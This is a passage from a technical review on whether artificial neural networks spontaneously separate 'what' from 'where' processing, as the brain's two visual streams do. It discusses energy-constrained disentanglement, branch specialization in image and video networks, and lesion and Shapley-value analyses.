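With 36 units and squared error, a different random seed alone could change the result. The networks trained on cross-entropy also learned better than the split networks trained on squared error, so the advantage of splitting appeared with the weaker training method.

A short calculation suggests why the formula matters. Each output unit squashes its total input into an activation y between 0 and 1. If the target is t, the correction to the total input is proportional to

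- (y − t) · y · (1 − y) for squared error
- (y − t) for cross-entropy

If an output should be on but has an activation of 0.01, squared error's extra factor is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, so its correction is about a hundred times weaker than cross-entropy's. Outputs often get stuck like this when only one unit in nine should be on, because a network can remove much of its error by turning every output off. If a hidden unit serves both tasks, the weak correction from a stuck shape output is easily outweighed by corrections from the position outputs. Cross-entropy avoids these weak corrections, so it may also remove much of the reason to separate the tasks.

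Physical limits can restore the reason to separate the two tasks. In later simulations by Bowers and Bullinaria, connections grew through simulated tissue. Modules appeared only when the researchers limited connection length and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. The brain has similar limits on its wiring, but an ordinary artificial network has no penalty for long connections. If these limits are why the brain has two streams, there is little reason to expect two streams in such a network.

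Bullinaria also warns anyone hoping to repeat Pohl's lesion results in a network that the apparent double dissociations in early models without modules were artefacts of the models' small size. Strong double dissociations seem to require some kind of modularity, though it can arise within a single network.

### Saving energy with separate units

More recently, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied which code uses the least activity. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, they borrow two constraints from biology. Activations can't be negative, since a neuron can't fire fewer than zero times, and activity uses energy, measured as the average squared activation. They prove that under these constraints, the linear code that uses the least energy is "disentangled", meaning that each unit responds to at most one factor. This is stricter than the factored codes described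 earlier, which can also use directions that span several units.

Suppose the factors e₁, e₂ and so on are independent, each with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Unit j has the activation

z_j = M_j1 · e₁ + M_j2 · e₂ + … + b_j

where each M is a weight and b_j is a baseline that keeps the activation from going below zero. To stop the network from saving energy by going silent, the proof fixes the total variance of the units at C. With the smallest possible baselines, the energy is then

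energy = (1 + a²/σ²) · C + a² · (sum over all units j and all k ≠ l of |M_jk| · |M_jl|)

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if each unit has nonzero weights on at most one factor, and any mixing makes it larger.

To see why mixing factors increases activation, let e₁ stand for an object's height-to-width ratio and e₂ for its horizontal position, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A mixed unit might respond with 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂. Because the factors are independent, e₁ can be near −1 when e₂ is near 1, which brings the response down to about −1.4. The unit therefore needs a baseline of 1.4 to keep its activation from going negative. Its average squared activation is its variance, 1/3, plus 1.4², or about 2.29. A second mixed unit with the response 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ has the same average, so the pair totals about 4.59. Two separate units, e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, carry the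 same information with baselines of only 1, and their total is 2.67.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only certain linear mixtures of the factors. Its published proof contained an error, and the corrected version adds the assumption that the code is linear. Whittington and colleagues use a mixed code to show why this assumption is necessary. In one pair of units, one is active when e₁ + e₂ is positive and the other when it is negative. A second pair does the same for e₁ − e₂. No unit needs a baseline, and with suitable scaling the energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same limit on its output weights.

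Separate units can do the same, with one pair for e₁ and another for e₂. Their energy is the average of e₁² + e₂², which is also 2/3, so in this example saving energy gives no reason to prefer a separated code or a mixed one. Many ordinary networks can form such pairs because their units output zero whenever their input is negative, and the proof doesn't cover these networks.

The evidence for those networks comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on six independent factors, under both constraints. When the inputs were nonlinear functions of the factors, the early layers mixed the factors and the later layers separated them. In simpler linear networks, dropping any one constraint produced mixed codes. Designers often penalise large weights but less often penalise activity, so a typical network is only partly constrained in this way.

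### Which combinations occur

Identity and location are seldom independent in real images. Aeroplanes tend to be near the top and shoes near the bottom. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that separation can persist despite this kind of correlation. Separation depends mostly on whether the extreme values of the factors ever occur together.

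For two factors s₁ and s₂, each shifted to have an average of zero, their condition is

(min of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ · (average of s₁s₂) > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

The minima and the average are over all images in the dataset, and by convention each factor's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. If the inequality holds for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂, the linear code with the lowest penalty has separate units. If it fails for any pair, that code mixes the factors in at least some units. The left side reflects the penalty for a mixed unit, whose baseline depends on how low the two factors can go together. The right side contains the baselines of two separate units, which depend on how low each factor can go alone.

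Let s₁ be shape, from tall and thin (−1) to short and wide (+1), and let s₂ be position, from left (−1) to right (+1). Three small datasets illustrate the condition. In the first, the four extreme combinations are equally common. In the second, tall shapes are usually on the left and wide shapes on the right, with a correlation of 0.6, but all four combinations still occur. In the third, extreme shapes appear only in the middle and medium shapes only at the edges. The mixed code in the table uses one unit for (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and one for (s₁ − s₂)/√2, each with the smallest baseline it needs.

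| Dataset | Energy of separate units | Energy of mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| All four corners, equally common | 4 | 6 |
| All four corners, correlation 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| No corners, correlation 0 | 3 | 2 |

With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the inequality becomes 4 > 2 for the first dataset and 5.2 > 2 for the second. It holds for other weights too, because when all four corners are present, it fails only if the factors are perfectly correlated. For the third dataset it becomes 1 > 2, which is false. Mixing is favored there even though the factors are uncorrelated, because they never reach their lowest values together, so a mixed unit needs only a small baseline.

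Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea on a modern variant of the 1989 task. Their network took a 9 × 9 grid with one lit cell as input and was trained to output which of nine regions contained the cell ("where") and the cell's position within that region ("what"). In another version, the "what" was one of nine letter-like shapes. All 25 hidden units fed both outputs. When training included every combination of "what" and "where" and constrained the network to non-negative activations, low activity and small weights, the hidden units divided into a "what" group and a "where" group. Without these constraints, the units responded to both.

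The researchers then removed some combinations. Removing a single image from one corner of the range changed little, but removing more of that corner produced mixed units. Removing images along the diagonals did not produce them. The separation was unprompted in that the hidden layer had no branches, although the training labels specified which two factors to report. The "range" can also be artificial. The network reported the "what" as a number from one to nine, and for letter-like shapes, which letter gets nine is arbitrary.

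The theory may also explain why two experiments on rats gave different results. Both studied grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. The cells' firing pattern stretched towards rewards in one experiment but stayed purely spatial in the other. In the first, rewards stayed in fixed places throughout the day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, the rats also had periods with randomly placed rewards. Dorrell and colleagues trained simulated networks in rooms of both kinds, and the codes for position and reward stayed separate unless every room had fixed rewards. The simulations fit both experiments, but those results were already known, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

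In another of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classed the units for the third as mixed. Some apparent mixing of "what" and "where" could likewise come from a variable that nobody measured.

Taken literally, the condition gives a combination that occurs once in a million images as much weight as a common one, because it assumes that the network must reproduce every factor perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare combinations. Separation in a network trained on photographs should therefore depend on whether unusual pairings, such as a shoe at the top of the picture, are common enough to affect training.

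### Learning without labels

The networks of Rueckl and Bullinaria, like the one with the 9 × 9 grid, were given the correct shape and position during training, but many image networks learn from pictures alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such learning can't recover the true factors without built-in assumptions about both the data and the model.

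A simple case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose a shape number s and a position number p are independent, and both follow the same bell curve with mean 0. Define two new numbers:

u = (s + p)/√2 and v = (s − p)/√2

The variables u and v follow the same bell curve as s and p. They are also independent, because their covariance is half the variance of s minus half the variance of p, which is zero, and zero covariance guarantees independence for bell curves of this kind. For any program that draws images from s and p, a second program can start from u and v, recover s = (u + v)/√2 and p = (u − v)/√2, and produce the same images with the same frequencies. We therefore cannot tell from unlabelled images, however many we have, whether the "true" factors are shape and position or their sum and difference. The same argument applies to factors that follow other distributions, because they can be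 stretched into bell curves, rotated in this way and stretched back.

This doesn't contradict Whittington and colleagues, whose proof assumes that the code is linear and that each factor has a limited range. Two evenly spread factors fill a square, and you can tell from the position of its corners which axes are the original ones. A two-dimensional bell curve looks the same from every angle, so its shape gives no way to identify the original axes.

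Locatello and colleagues also compared existing methods in a large set of experiments. The methods achieved the statistical properties they were designed for, but the researchers could not pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels. More disentanglement also did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn a new task. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement sometimes give conflicting results for the same networks.

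If an image network separates "what" from "where" without labels, something in its design or its data must have favoured that division over the many alternatives. The grid layout of many image networks is one candidate, since it treats position differently from every other property. Video data is another, because an object usually stays the same object when it moves.

### What separation costs when there are two objects

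In all the "what" and "where" simulations above, each image contained a single shape. With two shapes, a purely factored code is ambiguous, as mentioned earlier, because swapping their positions leaves the same units active. The additive form has the same ambiguity, so the problem doesn't depend on using separate units.

As before, shapes 1 and 2 contribute a₁ and a₂ to a layer's activations, and positions 1 and 2 contribute b₁ and b₂. Suppose also that the response to a scene is the sum of the responses to its objects. With shape 1 in position 1 and shape 2 in position 2, the layer holds

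(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)

If the shapes swap places, it holds

(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

The two sums have the same terms in a different order, so they are equal. Later layers can't distinguish the two cases, however complex they are, because they receive identical input in both.

Hinton and Lang saw a related failure in a network that recognised shapes regardless of viewpoint. When shown several shapes at once, the network sometimes assigned one shape the position of another. They could avoid these errors in normal circumstances only by tuning the network carefully.

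To tell the two scenes apart, at least one unit must have a nonzero value for

r(1,1) + r(2,2) − r(1,2) − r(2,1)

where r(s,p) is its response to shape s in position p. This quantity is zero for every additive unit, so only an interaction between shape and position can make it nonzero. The tables in the opening section give an example. For the additive unit, a circle in position 1 and a triangle in position 4 produce 1 + 9 = 10, and after a swap they produce 5 + 5 = 10. For the unit with a special liking for triangles on the far right, the sums are 1 + 21 = 22 and 5 + 5 = 10.

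The interaction can be as small as one unit. If we number the shapes and positions, we can add a unit to a factored code that multiplies each object's shape number by its position number and sums the products. Swapping two objects' positions changes this sum by (s₁ − s₂)(p₁ − p₂), which is never zero if both the shapes and the positions differ, so the unit can distinguish the two arrangements of any such pair, at least without noise. It can fail with three objects. Shapes 1, 2 and 3 give 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 in positions 1, 3 and 2, and 2 + 2 + 9 = 13 in positions 2, 1 and 3.

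A network can also avoid the sum by storing each object separately or by using attention to read one object at a time. Otherwise, a network that has to represent which object is where must partly mix "what" and "where", so complete separation would hurt its performance in any scene with more than one object.

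## Experiments with networks built with parallel branches

In the small simulations, researchers either divided the hidden units by hand or set up a process that could divide them, such as a competition between experts. Researchers can also build two identical branches, give both the same input and a single shared objective, and see whether training makes them different. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues tried this with video in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (2021) and compared the branches with mouse visual cortex.

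### Two branches that predict video

The network's first layer takes short clips as input and passes its output to two branches, each with ten blocks of layers. The branches have the same design but different random starting weights, and they exchange no information before the network joins their outputs at the end. For comparison, the researchers trained a network with one branch. It had twice as many channels as each of the two branches, so both networks had the same total number of channels.

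Both networks learned by contrastive predictive coding, which needs no labels:

1. The network turns each block of five frames into a list of numbers.
2. A further network with a memory combines the lists from five successive blocks.
3. From this summary, it predicts the lists for the next three blocks.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that each prediction matches the list for the true block better than the lists for wrong ones.

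For a single prediction, training tries to reduce

loss = −log( exp(match with the true block) / sum of exp(match with each wrong block) )

Computing a match means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The formula has no terms for objects, motion or position, so the network can keep whatever information helps it pick out the true future.

The training videos came from UCF101, a set of 13,320 YouTube clips showing 101 kinds of action. The researchers shrank the clips to 64 × 64 pixels because mice have coarse vision. After training, they showed the networks natural movies that mice had watched while the Allen Brain Observatory, a public data project, recorded from their visual cortex.

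The comparison used representational similarity analysis. For each brain area, the researchers made a table of how similar its responses were for every pair of moments in the movie. They made the same kind of table for each network layer and measured how well the two tables agreed. A layer scores highly if moments that produce similar responses in the brain area also produce similar responses in the layer, even if no single unit behaves like any neuron.

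### Sorting the mouse areas

The experiment used five areas, which neuroscientists call V1, LM, PM, AL and AM. Earlier anatomical and physiological work suggested that LM was the most ventral and AM the most dorsal. Bakhtiari and colleagues placed the other three by comparing their responses with those of LM and AM. If r(A, LM) is the similarity between area A and LM, the ventral score of A is

r(A, LM) / (r(A, LM) + r(A, AM))

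and the dorsal score is the same fraction with r(A, AM) on top. By this measure V1 and PM joined LM in the ventral group, and AL joined AM in the dorsal group. V1 feeds both streams in primates, so its place in the ventral group means only that its responses resemble LM's more than AM's.

The two streams are also less distinct in mice than in monkeys. *What and Where*, a review of how visual sensitivity varies with location, describes the mouse streams as defined largely by anatomy, with fairly subtle differences in what their cells respond to. The clearest difference is that the dorsal areas cover the lower part of the visual field and the ventral areas cover the upper part. Some of the contrast between LM and AM may therefore come from differences between the top and bottom of the movie.

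### When a dorsal-like branch appeared

The researchers varied the number of branches and the training objective separately. For the second objective, they trained the networks on the same UCF101 clips to classify the action in each.

| | Predicting the video | Naming the action |
|---|---|---|
| One branch | Resembled the ventral areas | Resembled the ventral areas |
| Two branches | One branch resembled the ventral areas, the other the dorsal areas | Both branches resembled the ventral areas |

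The single-branch network that learned by prediction matched the three ventral areas better than the other models in the initial comparison, but it matched AM no better than an untrained network did. With two branches, the match to AM was far better than the untrained network's, but the match to AL was about the same as with one branch, so the improvement in dorsal similarity came mostly from AM.

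Seven of ten training runs, each with different random starting weights, produced one branch of each kind. The table gives the average best match to the most dorsal and most ventral areas, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Runs | Match to AM (dorsal) | Match to LM (ventral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch of each kind | 7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Both branches more dorsal-like | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both branches more ventral-like | 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

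When the branches split, the dorsal match was 0.09 higher than in the two runs where both branches became ventral-like, and the ventral match was the same. Bakhtiari (2022) said in a later talk that the random seed also affects which branch takes which role, and that the deciding factors were still unclear.

The action-naming result shows that two branches and moving images are not enough to produce the split. Prediction may not be the only training task that can produce it, and Bakhtiari and colleagues accept that a better mix of labelled tasks might also work. They also tested SlowFast, an action-naming network whose two branches sample the video at different rates. It matched AL and PM better than their own network did, but it had trained on about fifty times as many clips, so the cause of its advantage is uncertain.

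### What the two branches could do

To see what information each branch held, the researchers froze the weights and trained a simple classifier on the branch's last layer. The classifier had to either sort small photographs into ten categories or report which of four directions a field of dots was moving in, with some dots moving at random.

| | Objects (chance 10%) | Motion (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
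| Ventral-like branch | 38.1% | 26.9% |
| Dorsal-like branch | 33.2% | 73.8% |
| Single-branch network | 58.8% | 43.9% |

The difference is very large on the motion task but only five points on objects. The ventral-like branch had lost nearly all usable information about motion, while the dorsal-like branch retained a fair amount about objects. The dorsal-like branch could also pool weak evidence. When only a fifth of the dots moved together, its accuracy was still just under 40%, and at an intermediate level of noise it improved as it saw more frames, which the ventral-like branch did not.

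These classifiers are probes, so they measure what information each branch contains. Nobody silenced the branches to look for a double dissociation like Pohl's. Direction of motion is also different from location. A branch could detect that the dots were drifting left without representing where any of them was, so it is safer to call this a division between shape and motion than between "what" and "where".

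### The competition account

Bakhtiari and colleagues think that shape and motion compete for the same units in a network with a single branch. The network needs information about both to predict the next frames, but a good representation of shape stays the same when the object moves, and a good representation of motion stays the same when the shape changes. In a single branch, the units would end up representing shape, perhaps because it does more to reduce the loss. A second branch provides units that can represent motion. This is close to the interference that Rueckl and colleagues had in mind in 1989, except that here both demands come from one objective.

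Some of the evidence fits this. As the single-branch network trained, its dorsal match tended to fall when its ventral match rose, with a correlation of −0.54. With two branches, the correlation was −0.18. The runs that split also ended up predicting better, with the true block among their top three guesses 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the runs that didn't split.

But only three runs failed to split, and a correlation between similarity scores is an indirect sign of competition. The single-branch network also predicted about as well as the split one (94.6% against 93.5%, not a significant difference), which suggests that competition did little harm. Bakhtiari and colleagues point out that the split network used 285,000 weights instead of 435,000, so branching may still have made it more efficient. The single branch wasn't devoted entirely to shape either, since responses in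 AM predicted about 39% of its units better than responses in LM did. The researchers suggest testing for competition more directly by training the network on artificial videos in which an experimenter controls shape and motion separately.

### Image classifiers divide along other lines

Branches had already specialised by accident in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Its designers split the early layers into two branches to fit the network on two graphics processors. After training, one branch's first layer held mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other's held mostly colour detectors. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same specialisation occurs when AlexNet is retrained, when other networks have the same early split, and when the training photographs show places instead of objects.

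They found sharper examples in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier with four branches in most of its layers. One early layer has 256 units, of which 32 belong to its smallest branch. All nine of the layer's detectors for colour versus black and white are in that branch. If each detector had landed in a random place, the chance of this would be about

(32/256)⁹ = (1/8)⁹, or 1 in 134 million.

In the next layer, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch with a fifth of the units, which is even less likely to happen by chance. However, the branches also differ in filter size. The smallest branch has the largest filters (5 × 5), which might simply suit certain patterns. Voss and colleagues reply that filter size alone can't explain why the same type of branch collects colour detectors in one layer and curve detectors in the next.

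One suggested explanation is that specialisation reinforces itself. If the second half of a branch happens to use curves, training favours pieces of curves in the first half, which make it easier for the second half to build more curve detectors. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition (2022)* analyses mathematically how gradient descent, the usual training method, contributes to this process. In its image-generating networks, the branches divided pictures of animals into components such as fur.

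Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, extended AlexNet's two-branch split through all five of its convolutional layers, which scan the image with filters, and trained 16 copies. In 12 copies, the first-layer filters in one branch were significantly more selective for colour than those in the other. In ten, the branches differed in how strongly they preferred edges at a particular angle. By the last two layers, the branches differed in colour selectivity in all 16 copies. However, copies with a stronger colour split were no more accurate (the correlation between the two measures was 0.03), so the separation had no visible benefit for the task.

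Tamura also deleted one branch at a time by setting its final output to zero. In one copy, the intact network's top five guesses included the correct label for 52% of images. This fell to 22% without one branch and 29% without the other. Across the 16 copies, deleting the colour branch mainly hurt recognition of animate things, such as animals, while deleting the shape branch hurt recognition of animate and inanimate things alike. This isn't a double dissociation, because neither deletion mainly affected inanimate things.

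An earlier version of the study, *Spontaneous segregation of visual information between parallel streams* (Tamura, 2023), did describe a double dissociation, in which the colour branch mattered for inanimate things and the shape branch for animate ones. The role of the colour branch changed between versions, so the deletion results look less secure than the split between colour and shape. That split appeared again in *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream* (Tamura, 2025), where the first layer had 32 small branches that merged in pairs. In a representative copy of the network, edge filters gathered in one half of the resulting tree and colour filters in the other.

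The 2024 study also shows why similarity scores need careful interpretation. In the first layer, the two branches arranged a set of 1,000 images in much the same way, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.95, even when one branch had many colour filters and the other had few. So a branch could also score high against a mouse brain area even if its units respond to very different features from the area's cells.

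None of these classifiers divided into "what" and "where". There was little reason for them to, because their only task was to name the object, and location matters for that only when it helps identify the object. Some of their branches do represent location, but together with identity. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied InceptionV1's later layers with sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. In two of these layers, the 5 × 5 branch had patterns that responded to animals on the left or right of the picture, or facing left or right. Bozoukov gives examples of these patterns rather than a full count.

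### Streams with roles assigned in advance

Designers can build a "what" stream and a "where" stream into a network. ReGraph, the video network described earlier, gives its two streams different inputs and different pretrained parts. Kang and colleagues trained it to recognise 33 kinds of hand action, such as pushing something from left to right, and then removed parts of the design.

| Design | Accuracy |
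|---|---|
| Full model | 74.57% |
| No signals from dorsal to ventral | 72.25% |
| Dorsal stream only | 71.69% |
| Two streams with the same kind of input, no signals between them | 69.78% |
| Ventral stream only | 60.38% |

Adding a ventral stream to the dorsal one raised accuracy by only 0.56 points when the streams couldn't communicate, even though it doubled the amount of input. Letting the dorsal stream send signals to the ventral one added another 2.32 points. A network with two streams that received matching inputs did worse than the dorsal stream alone. Each of its streams saw five frames, while the dorsal stream alone saw twelve, so the number of frames may matter more than the number of streams for recognising actions. VideoMAE, a standard video network without the two streams, reached 80.4% on the same actions.

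Kang and colleagues also tested whether the streams' learning about actions carried over to new objects. They trained probes to classify the action from each layer's activity, then tested them on clips with objects that were not in the probes' training set. The figures are averages over four layers.

| Design | Dorsal stream | Ventral stream |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsal stream only | 78.0% | – |
| Two streams, no signals between them | 87.0% | 58.4% |
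| Full model | 84.9% | 76.4% |

The dorsal stream generalised better in both two-stream designs, as expected from its inputs and pretraining. In the full model, the ventral stream's accuracy rose from 59.7% in its second layer to 95.9% in its third. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the signals from the dorsal stream, whose learned strength had also grown by that layer. If they are right, the "what" stream in the most accurate version of ReGraph takes in much of what the dorsal stream computes, similar to how the two streams in the brain exchange information.

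They also removed some of the dorsal stream's attention patterns from the last layer. Accuracy on new objects was 89.1% when they removed the most grid-like patterns and 95.1% when they removed the least grid-like ones. Under heavy noise, accuracy was 61.2% and 75.2%, respectively. The grid-like patterns therefore seem to improve this network's accuracy.

ReGraph's streams differ in both input and pretraining, so it is hard to say which difference matters more. On a related question, Choi et al. (2023), in *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation*, speculate from their own model that the brain's streams differ more because of their goals than their inputs from the eye.

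### Recognising objects and grasping them

Few of these networks perform tasks like reaching for a cup, the kind Goodale and Milner's theory is about. In *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) trained networks both to name an object and to choose where to grasp it. Their images showed about 450 three-dimensional objects from many angles and in various positions and sizes. One network had a single pathway, while the other split into two after shared early layers. Both had the same overall capacity, so extra size could not explain any advantage.

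The split network learned to grasp in fewer passes through the training data and was just as good at naming. The researchers then tested the networks on new viewpoints, new objects of familiar kinds, and new kinds of object. In the first two tests, both networks improved more at grasping than one trained only on grasping, so learning to name objects seems to have helped. With new kinds of object, only the split network kept this advantage.

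Mirebrahimi and colleagues also examined the corrections each task made to the weights during training. The two tasks interfered with each other in the late layers, and splitting those layers reduced the interference. The shared early layers still helped both tasks. These results support the argument from the 1989 simulations, using a larger network and more realistic images. They also suggest that the split should come late, because dividing the network from the start would have given up the early processing that helped both tasks.

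*Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* cites work by Han and Sereno in which networks with separate pathways for identity and location had an advantage when the image contained several objects. This seems to conflict with the point that factored codes fail when a scene contains two objects. But the separation may be incomplete. A pathway trained to name objects may still keep some information about where they are, as the monkey's ventral stream does, and later layers could use that information to match each object to its location.

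### What branches explain and what the objective adds

Branches make specialisation more likely because they limit which units can work together. In a commentary published with the work of Voss and colleagues, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes draw a parallel with the brain's two visual streams. They argue that if specialisation needs no instructions specific to each branch, then whatever physically separates the pathways during development could be critical. But Voss and colleagues also found signs of similar groupings in networks without branches, so the effect of branches may partly be to make an existing division easier to see.

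The training objective has more influence over what the branches specialise in. Networks that only had to name objects separated colour from edges, while a network that had to predict video usually separated shape from motion. When Bakhtiari and colleagues kept the two branches and the videos but changed the objective to naming actions, neither branch resembled the dorsal stream any more. A second branch can therefore let a network represent motion or location separately, but the objective also has to make that information useful.

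Studies of networks with identical branches have so far tested colour, edges, shape and motion, but not position. The networks that did have to handle position were designed with a division of labour in mind. The decisive experiment for "what" and "where" in the strict sense would give two identical branches a task that requires both an object's identity and its position, then silence each branch in turn.

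## Experiments with a single undivided network

In a network with a single path, each layer passes its output to the next, and the wiring doesn't provide a second stream. If separate units for "what" and "where" still develop, the cause must be the tasks, the images or the way the network learns. A single undivided network is therefore the strongest test of whether the separation arises without being built in.

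Researchers have mostly run the test by training one network on two tasks at once and then measuring how much each unit contributes to each task. The small networks described earlier suggest that the units could either specialize in one task or serve both. Some of those networks shared their hidden units between the tasks, and the one trained on the 9 × 9 grid separated "what" from "where" only under limits on activity and weights that designers seldom apply together.

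### Related and unrelated tasks

Scholte and colleagues (2017) proposed that the brain's visual system has a ventral pathway for perception and a dorsal pathway for action because it has to minimize several cost functions at once, one for each of its unrelated tasks. To study the effect of multiple cost functions in an artificial network, they trained one copy of AlexNet on two related tasks and another on two unrelated tasks. Both copies saw the same images, so any difference between them had to come from the tasks.

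They then estimated how much each unit contributed to each task. In the network with related tasks, units at every depth tended to contribute to both. In the network with unrelated tasks, the early layers were shared, but sharing decreased in the later layers towards the output. This would be expected if early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any visual task, while later layers compute outputs specific to each task.

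Networks trained separately provide similar evidence. The news report *AI Is Seeing Double* describes a comparison between image networks trained to estimate a few spatial properties and others trained to name hundreds of kinds of object. Their early and middle layers arranged images in very similar ways, so "where" and "what" seem to require much of the same processing.

However, the unrelated task in Scholte and colleagues' experiment was reading text, not locating objects. Reading is a form of recognition, so the network separated one kind of "what" from another. Identity and location might behave more like a related pair of tasks, since the macaque recordings of Hong and colleagues suggest that both may emerge from the same processing. The experiment tested only one related pair and one unrelated pair, so it's hard to say how different two tasks must be before a network stops sharing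 units between them.

### Faces and objects

The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether such regions could arise just because processing faces separately from other objects is a good way to recognise both. They first trained one network to recognise faces and another to recognise objects. Each network was poor at the other's task, so the features that work for one task are not enough for the other.

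Dobs and colleagues then trained a single network on both face and object recognition and looked for a division inside it. They ranked its filters by importance for each task, then silenced the top filters in each ranking. Silencing the top face filters mainly harmed face recognition, and silencing the top object filters mainly harmed object recognition. This is a double dissociation like the one in Pohl's monkeys, although the network had no branches.

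Segregation was weaker when food or cars replaced faces. The degree of segregation therefore seems to depend on the categories, and faces may be an unusually favourable case.

As with reading and object recognition, both of these tasks concern identity. They also differ from "what" and "where" in that each task has its own pictures. The face task uses photographs of faces and the object task uses photographs of other things, so a filter can specialise in faces just by responding only when a face is present. This can't happen with identity and location, because every object has both. A unit that specialises in location has to respond to the same pictures as a unit that specialises in identity, but to different information in them.

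Han and Sereno make a related objection in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*. They regard face and object recognition as a single goal, determining identity, applied to two sets of categories. They suggest that one pathway may be enough for a single goal, but that reporting different attributes of the same object may need separate pathways. In their preliminary simulations, networks with two pathways were more accurate than undivided ones for every pair of attributes they tried, chosen from identity, brightness, orientation and location.

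One reason they give for this kind of advantage is that two pathways need fewer weights. If each pathway has 100 units per layer, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer of its own pathway, there are 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 connections between neighbouring layers. An undivided network with 200 units per layer has 200 × 200 = 40,000. Setting half of those weights to zero would reproduce the divided network exactly, so the undivided network's lower accuracy suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably find that solution, at least with a limited number of examples.

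### Naming objects and planning a grasp

In a November 2025 preprint, *From Tasks to Topology*, Reza, Jordan and colleagues trained a single convolutional network both to classify three-dimensional objects and to predict how to grasp them. This pair of tasks matches Goodale and Milner's theory more closely. The network has to use an object's orientation, size and shape, as well as its position, to choose a grasp. Both tasks apply to the same object, so the network can't use the shortcut available with faces.

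Reza and colleagues report that two functionally distinct pathways emerged, one for perception and one for action, with rich communication between them. Features selective for one task or the other developed gradually from layer to layer. This agrees with Scholte and colleagues' finding that overlap fell for unrelated tasks.

To measure each feature's role, they used Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one contributed. In a network, the players can be units and the winnings can be the score on a task. The method switches the units on one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score rises when each unit joins:

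Shapley value of a unit = average over all orders of (score with the unit and those before it − score with only those before it)

Suppose three units, A, B and C, help a network name objects, and A and B are exact duplicates. The naming score, in points above chance, depends on which units are on.

| Units switched on | Naming score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| C only | 10 |
| A only, B only, or A and B | 30 |
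| A and C, B and C, or all three | 40 |

If we silence A or B alone in the full network, the score stays at 40, because the other does the same job. Silencing C lowers the score to 30. Anyone who silenced one unit at a time would conclude that only C mattered.

The Shapley value corrects this by averaging each unit's contribution over the six orders in which the units can join. A adds 30 points in the three orders where it joins before B and nothing in the other three, so its value is 15. B also gets 15. C adds 10 points in every order, so its value is 10. The values add up to 40, the score of the full network.

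The number of combinations of units doubles with each added unit. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample. Many combinations also leave the network badly damaged, and a unit may behave differently in a damaged network than in the intact one.

The meaning of a Shapley value depends on the players and the score. *Deep learning and eye tracking* applies a related method, SHAP, to the inputs of a network that predicted a target's location from people's eye movements. The players were eye positions at particular moments, and the values showed which moments the network relied on. *Characterizing dynamic functional connectivity subnetwork contributions in narrative classification with Shapley values* cites a study of the macaque brain by Kötter and colleagues, in which the score was the number of strongly connected groups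 of areas. A high value in that study means that an area is important to the wiring, but not necessarily to recognising or grasping anything.

In Reza and colleagues' network, each feature has one value for classification and one for grasping. A feature with a high grasping value and a low classification value is selective for action. These values describe the feature's role, but we can't tell from them whether it belongs to a pathway. In a pathway, the action features of one layer should get most of their input from the action features of the previous layer.

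If each layer has 50 action features and 50 perception features, all connected at random with equal strength, an action feature gets half its input from other action features. In a network with a separate action pathway, that share would need to be well above half. Rich communication between the groups matches what anatomists find between the brain's two streams, but it also brings the share closer to half, the level expected with no streams. The preprint had "dorsal and ventral streams" in its subtitle. A version submitted to a journal in 2026 has "stream-like organization" instead, which is easier to defend.

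Mirebrahimi and colleagues' work on the same two abilities is another reason for caution. Each of their roughly 150,000 pictures came with a category label and two end points for a grasp, computed from the object's geometry. They found that the two tasks interfered with each other in the late layers. If their undivided network had fully separated the tasks by itself, few late units would have served both, and the tasks would have interfered little.

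Reza and colleagues also compared their network with human EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG can time this activity to within a few milliseconds but is poor at locating it in the brain. Signals resembling the network's ventral features appeared early and again late. In between, signals resembling the ventral and the dorsal features occurred together.

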